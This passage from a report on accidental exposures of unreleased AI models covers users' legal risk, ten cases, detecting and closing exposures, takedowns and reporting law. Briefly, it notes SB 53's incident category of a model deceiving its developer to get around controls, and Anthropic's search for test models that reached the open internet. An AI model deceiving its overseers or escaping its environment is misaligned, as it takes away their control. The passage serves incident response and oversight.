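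The law is less clear on altering a name in a web address, as the o1 users did. The defence would argue that the server had no check to get past, and that typing an address is an ordinary use of the web. A prosecutor would reply that the user knew the model was not yet open to them and went around the menu to reach it. Neither the Supreme Court's footnote nor the Third Circuit's ruling settles this argument. The user would face more risk in Britain, given the Cuthbert case. Courts in EU countries that follow the directive closely would have to decide whether an unlisted name counts as a security measure, and it seems doubtful that it does. Someone who uses a program to try thousands of names will find it harder to claim they were only curious.

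Using another person's credentials is by far the legally riskiest of the three. A password or an API key is a technical gate even on the narrowest reading of the CFAA, and the account's owner usually has no right to let others use it. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), another federal appeals court upheld the conviction of David Nosal, whose associates had used a current employee's password after the company revoked their own access. The judges stressed the revocation, so the decision doesn't settle every case of password sharing. Using a key left in a public file, as xAI's was, is no safer, because publishing a key by mistake doesn't give strangers permission to use it.

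The contractor in the Mythos case might have a better defence than the rest of the Discord group, who had no logins of their own. If the contractor's login was valid and the vendor's system let it call Mythos, the contractor was arguably authorised to use the model, whatever the work contract said. People who exploited a flaw to get a key, as Anthropic says some contractors did, would have trouble arguing either point.

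In all three situations, it is also unclear whether a model's reply counts as information under the CFAA. The Act punishes people for obtaining information, and it defines exceeding authorised access in terms of information "in the computer", but a reply doesn't exist until the model generates it. A court might still treat the reply as information, especially if it revealed private training data, but there seems to be no ruling on this yet.

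### Terms of service and good-faith research

The company's terms of service apply even if no crime has occurred. AI companies commonly forbid users from bypassing restrictions, and can close the account of anyone who does or sue for breach of contract. Few would sue a customer for clicking on a menu entry, but losing an account can be serious for someone whose work depends on it.

Researchers have some protection in the US. In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research, which it defined as testing for or fixing a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, mainly to improve security. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own law. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, as originally passed, has no defence for research.

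A company can also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its published rules. The promise covers only that company's own systems, so a researcher who found a way to Mythos through a vendor would have needed the vendor's permission as well as Anthropic's. These protections also depend on good faith, which usually covers sending one harmless request to confirm a flaw and then reporting it, but not continuing to use the model in private, even harmlessly.

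## Detecting, closing and reporting an exposure

Users and researchers often learn of an exposure before the company does. The table lists ten known cases in order of how long the exposure lasted, with those of unknown duration at the end.

| Case | Who noticed first | How long it lasted | How the company closed it | What it could not take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingfall, 2025 | Users | About 20 minutes | Removed the model from AI Studio | Posted pictures and test results |
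| o1, 2024 | Users | About 2 hours | Fixed a fault it did not describe | Answers, and news of the model's image skills |
| Sora, 2024 | The protesting testers announced it | About 3 hours | Paused early access for all testers | Videos that visitors had made |
| Grok, July 2025 | Unclear | 16 hours | Switched off the bot, then deleted the old instructions | Copies of the posts, advice on a break-in |
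| Mythos Preview, 2026 | The group of users told Bloomberg | 2 to 3 weeks | Revoked the access | Anything the group saved |
| Sonnet 4 routing, 2025 | Users | About 6 weeks | Corrected the routing, one service at a time | Work based on poor answers |
| xAI key, 2025 | GitGuardian | At least 59 days | Repository removed, date of revocation unknown | Any answers from the private models |
| Anthropic's content store, 2026 | Outsiders, and a reporter told Anthropic | Unknown | Made the files private | The plans for Mythos |
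| Claude Code source, 2026 | Chaofan Shou, an outside programmer | Unknown | Withdrew the package | Copies of the code |
| Codex menu, April 2026 | Users | Unknown | The names disappeared from the menu | Work done with the models |

### Why outsiders seem to notice first

According to public reports, outsiders found the exposure first in nine of the ten cases. But companies seldom publish the exposures that their own staff catch, so the public record overstates the share that outsiders find. Suppose companies have 100 exposures in a year. Staff find 90 of them first, and the companies publish two of those. Outsiders find the other ten first, and all ten reach the press. Outsiders would then account for ten of the 12 publicly known cases, or 83%, but only 10% of all exposures.

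Selection doesn't explain why some exposures lasted so long. xAI's key still worked 59 days after GitGuardian's first alert, and Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers for weeks while users complained. However many errors these companies catch internally, they were slow to fix these two even with outside help. The record also leaves out exposures known only to people who kept quiet, as the Discord group did for two weeks.

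A company needs a reporting address that outsiders can find and someone on duty who can cut off access to an exposed model at night. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, are asked to check social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users how to report a serious incident. xAI sent GitGuardian to its bug bounty programme, which is a slow way to report a key that still works.

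### Signals, and how each can miss

The most direct sign of an exposure is that a restricted model has answered an account that is not authorized to use it. The alarm needs a separate list of authorized accounts, compiled from contracts and staff records. If it uses the same list as the access check, a wrong entry will make both fail. Even with a correct list, the alarm can miss a borrowed login or a stolen key, because the request comes from an authorized account.

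Configuration fingerprints, the short codes that servers log with each answer, can reveal a retired prompt or an unapproved model on the live servers, but not whether an approved configuration is being served to the wrong users. OpenAI was preparing o1 for a limited group, so its fingerprint may well have been on the approved list during the two hours when anyone could use it. To detect this kind of exposure, the company has to check the fingerprint together with the type of account.

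A program can also search public posts, code and packages for the names of unreleased models. Such a search would probably have found Kingfall within minutes, but it would have missed a private Discord channel. It also misses screenshots unless the program can read text in images.

Sudden changes in output are easiest to detect when they produce something software can count. One of the other bugs in Anthropic's postmortem on the Sonnet 4 routing error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. It began on August 25, 2025, and Anthropic reversed the change that caused it on September 2. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. The routing error made answers somewhat worse but produced nothing that software could count in this way. Complaints are an even less reliable guide when the exposed model is better than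 the public one, because users rarely report answers that are better than usual.

### Confirming and closing

To confirm a report, an engineer can send a harmless request from an ordinary outside account and check the log to see which model answered. This should take a few minutes. If the model could help someone do serious harm, the company should cut off access first and investigate afterwards, since a false alarm causes only a short interruption. Anthropic acted on a suspicion in September 2025, when it rolled back its word-selection code on Sonnet 4 even though it could not reproduce the fault there.

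Switching off one model is the narrowest way to close an exposure. It works if the company knows which model is exposed and the switch takes effect on every server. If a stolen key gives access to 60 models, revoking the key is better. A rollback suits a fault introduced by a recent change, provided the older version is still safe. Stopping the whole service is right when the danger is serious and nobody yet knows how far the fault extends, as xAI did with the Grok bot on X.

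Suppose a company's programming tool handles 10,000 requests a minute. At 14:00 a change makes the unreleased `model-9` available to every user. At 14:12 somebody posts a screenshot, at 14:15 the name search finds it, and by 14:20 an engineer has confirmed the report. Outsiders are now sending `model-9` about 100 requests a minute. Preparing and checking a rollback will take 25 minutes. The company has these choices:

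| Action at 14:20 | Takes effect | Further outside requests answered by `model-9` | Ordinary requests interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off `model-9` | 14:22 | 200 | None |
| Roll back the 14:00 change | 14:45 | 2,500 | None |
| Stop the tool until the rollback is ready | 14:21 | 100 | About 240,000 |

The company should switch off `model-9` and then prepare the rollback. This leaves staff and partners without the model for the afternoon, but stopping the tool instead would interrupt 240,000 requests to prevent only 100 more answers from `model-9`.

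The decision changes if the switch doesn't work. Suppose the log for 14:24 still shows 30 outside requests a minute reaching `model-9`, because the tool also accepts the name `newest` and the switch blocks only the model's own ID. Other names may also reach the model. If `model-9` is an ordinary model a week from launch, engineers can look for those names while the tool keeps running. If it is a helpful-only variant that is good at biology, they should stop the tool at once, even though this interrupts about 200,000 requests before the rollback is ready at 14:45.

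The company can confirm that the opening is closed only by testing from outside. It should repeat the original request from an outside account, through every entry point, and check that the number of unauthorised answers falls to zero.

### When a rollback reopens something

Rolling back can expose a different configuration. Suppose that in release 81 of the same tool, users who chose `fast` got `model-4`. Release 82 retired `model-4`, because testers had found a way around its filters, and pointed `fast` to `model-5`. Release 83 came a day later and exposed `model-9`. The engineers distrust both recent releases, so they return to 81, which had run for a month without trouble. This removes `model-9`, but `fast` points to `model-4` again. Its weights are still on the servers, and the restored register lists it as released, so the access check lets everyone use it.

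Rolling back to release 82 would have avoided this, but an engineer handling an emergency may not remember which models each release retired. It is safer to keep the list of closed models outside the releases, where a rollback can't change it, and have every server check it before answering. In this example, the list would have blocked `model-4`. Users of `fast` would have got an error until somebody pointed the name to `model-5`, which is inconvenient but much better than serving them the retired model.

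Removing code that looks obsolete can cause trouble. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a fault that sometimes dropped the most likely next word. In August 2025 it removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault, which then began to affect users. A rollback also removes recent code, so it needs the same tests as any other change.

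### Evidence, reach and the people affected

Closing an exposure can destroy the evidence. A restart clears a server's memory, and a rollback may overwrite the settings that caused the fault. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission wants companies to record relevant information continuously, because this information is often "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost" by the time they learn of an incident.

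The emergency switch should therefore save a copy of the settings, routing rules, feature flags, assembled prompts and access lists before it changes anything. If saving them takes more than a few seconds, engineers can take one faulty server out of traffic and keep it for study while they repair the others. Users' conversations need more care, so the company can preserve only those that involve the exposed model, limit who may read them, and leave the rest under its ordinary deletion rules.

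To measure the reach of an exposure, the company counts the accounts that got answers, the requests they sent and the models that replied. In the example, the count starts at 14:00, when the change went live, or earlier if the log shows earlier calls. This search is short with a complete log but can be enormous without one, as Anthropic found when it looked for tests in which its models had reached the open internet. It searched about 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic found four cases, including one from January 2026 that it did not find until August. A company without good logs would face the same kind of search after an exposure, though it would be looking for people who had reached its models.

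The developer can also use the log to work out whom to notify. A programmer can't tell from a general notice whether the code Claude wrote on August 31, 2025 came from the wrong servers, but can recheck the work if given the dates and the affected conversations. Partners need to know if outsiders used their accounts. If somebody used the model to attack a system, that system's owner needs to know before anyone else.

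### What nobody can take back

Revoking access to a model stops new answers, but people keep the ones they already have. If an outsider had used Mythos Preview to find a flaw in a hospital's software, revoking access would not have fixed the flaw. A company can change a leaked code name or a guessable address in an afternoon, but competitors who learned of a planned feature or launch month will still know about it.

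Leaked code can spread faster than a company can remove it. The security company Trend Micro reports that copies of Claude Code's source reached thousands of GitHub repositories within hours. Anthropic responded with takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that lets copyright owners ask a website to remove copies of their work.

GitHub then disabled a repository with the leaked code and its whole network of forks, more than 8,100 repositories in total, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). One fork belonged to a developer known as Theo and contained none of the leaked code, only a small edit of Theo's own. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called the notice DMCA abuse. Anthropic later narrowed the notice to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which quotes PCMag. This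 was about 1% of the repositories that GitHub had disabled.

To prevent this kind of mistake, GitHub had promised in *A Better DMCA Process* to leave forks alone unless a notice named them, because a fork may differ a great deal from the original. It has made exceptions. After an earlier Anthropic notice in March 2025, GitHub (2025) disabled a whole network of 15 repositories because people were still making forks and Anthropic had already listed all those it knew of. A similar exception would explain what happened in 2026, when the network was more than 500 times larger.

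A narrow notice is fairer but slower. Under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, the owner of a repository that infringes only in part can get about one business day to remove that part. Thousands of people copied Claude Code in less time than that. Even a fast notice doesn't reach copies on private computers, and copyright protects the text of a program but not the plans it reveals. A takedown can make leaked code harder to find and discourage other companies from using it openly, but it is a poor way to keep a secret. A company that sends one should have a person check every repository on the list.

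### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and are enforceable from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A separate duty to report serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone oversees an AI system and its underlying model if the same company made both, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

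Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Under the code of practice, which companies may choose to sign, the first report is due within two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 for the other kinds of harm. The code also sets a five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including the theft of its weights. The Act's definition doesn't name such breaches, and the Act prevails where the two texts differ.

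California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers:

- unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or injury
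- harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack by a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but gives developers only 72 hours to report, counted from when they have good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, under the amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026). The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but the Act requires no reports until it takes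 effect on January 1, 2027.

On a plain reading, the three laws treat exposures as follows:

| Event | EU AI Act and code | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked prompt | No report | No report | No report |
| Brief public opening of an unreleased model | Report only if its use leads to one of the listed harms or, under the code, a serious cyber breach | Report only if it leads to an incident on the list above | As in California |
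| Unauthorised use of a restricted model | Same test | Same test, since sending requests to a model gives nobody its weights | As in California |

The Discord group's use of Mythos Preview would probably not qualify under any of them if the group only built simple websites. But a company can't know that until it checks its logs, and the EU code's deadlines can start from a reasonable suspicion.

A company can also break other rules without having an incident to report. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the day it "deploys" a new model, and a large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments. The law defines deploying as making a model available to others for use, and doesn't mention intent. A prosecutor could argue that an accidental exposure was a deployment without the required report. The company would reply that it never meant to offer the model,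 and no court seems to have decided the point. SB 53 also makes a large developer's published safety framework binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A large developer that promises strict access checks in its framework could therefore be fined if those checks are missing. Recital 115 of the EU AI Act lists accidental leaks and unauthorised releases among the dangers that a provider's security should address.

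The public may never see the reports that companies do file. California exempts them from public records requests and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. The April bulletin on Mythos from CAL-CSIC, a state centre, links to the centre's own channel for SB 53 reports but relies on press coverage for its account of the unauthorised access. This reliance on press coverage doesn't show whether Anthropic filed a report.

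A broader reporting duty would catch more near misses. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that could have caused harm as incidents, but it is hard to decide which events qualify. The OECD's automated monitor labelled TechCrunch's article on the leaked Grok personas an incident, meaning that harm had occurred, and 404 Media's article on the same leak a hazard, meaning that harm might occur. A clearer trigger would be any unauthorised answer from a model that the company had withheld for safety reasons. The company can check for this in the log without making a judgement about harm. Under this rule, regulators would have learned of the Mythos case even if the group had never talked to Bloomberg.

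### The public account and the repair

The EU code's list of what to report to the AI Office is also a good outline for a public account. The list includes the start and end dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the response and the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. After an exposure, the public also needs to know who could use the model and how many people did.

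Anthropic's postmortem on the Sonnet 4 routing error meets most of this standard. It gives dates, the share of requests affected on each service and the reasons tests missed the error. It also reports that the repair on Amazon Bedrock was unfinished. A customer could use it to decide which weeks of work to recheck. It doesn't say how much worse the answers were, which many customers would most have wanted to know.

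The four-sentence statement on the Claude Code leak, which Axios printed, addressed customers' most urgent question by ruling out the exposure of sensitive customer data and credentials. It left out how long the package was available, how many people downloaded it and which check had failed. Those omissions are acceptable on the first morning, when the company may not know the answers. But Boris Cherny's later posts on X supplied only some of these details, so outsiders still can't judge whether the repair was adequate. OpenAI gave even less information about the o1 exposure, explaining that it "ran into an issue".

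Companies have some reason to be brief, because details can show attackers where to look and may be used against the company in court. To avoid helping attackers, they can wait until the repair is complete and leave out addresses, keys and the exact rules of their filters. Reports to regulators carry less legal risk, since the European Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. Vague reassurance can also be a legal risk, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that reports "no evidence of misuse" should also say how many requests it examined and how far back its logs go.

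The account should also describe a repair that others can check. Before making a permanent fix, engineers can write an automatic test that reproduces the exposure, confirm that it fails on the faulty version, and run it on every later release. They should then run it on the company's other products, because a check missing from the website may also be missing from the phone app. If Anthropic had written such a test after the Claude Code leak of February 2025 and run it on every release, the test would have stopped the release of version 2.1.88.
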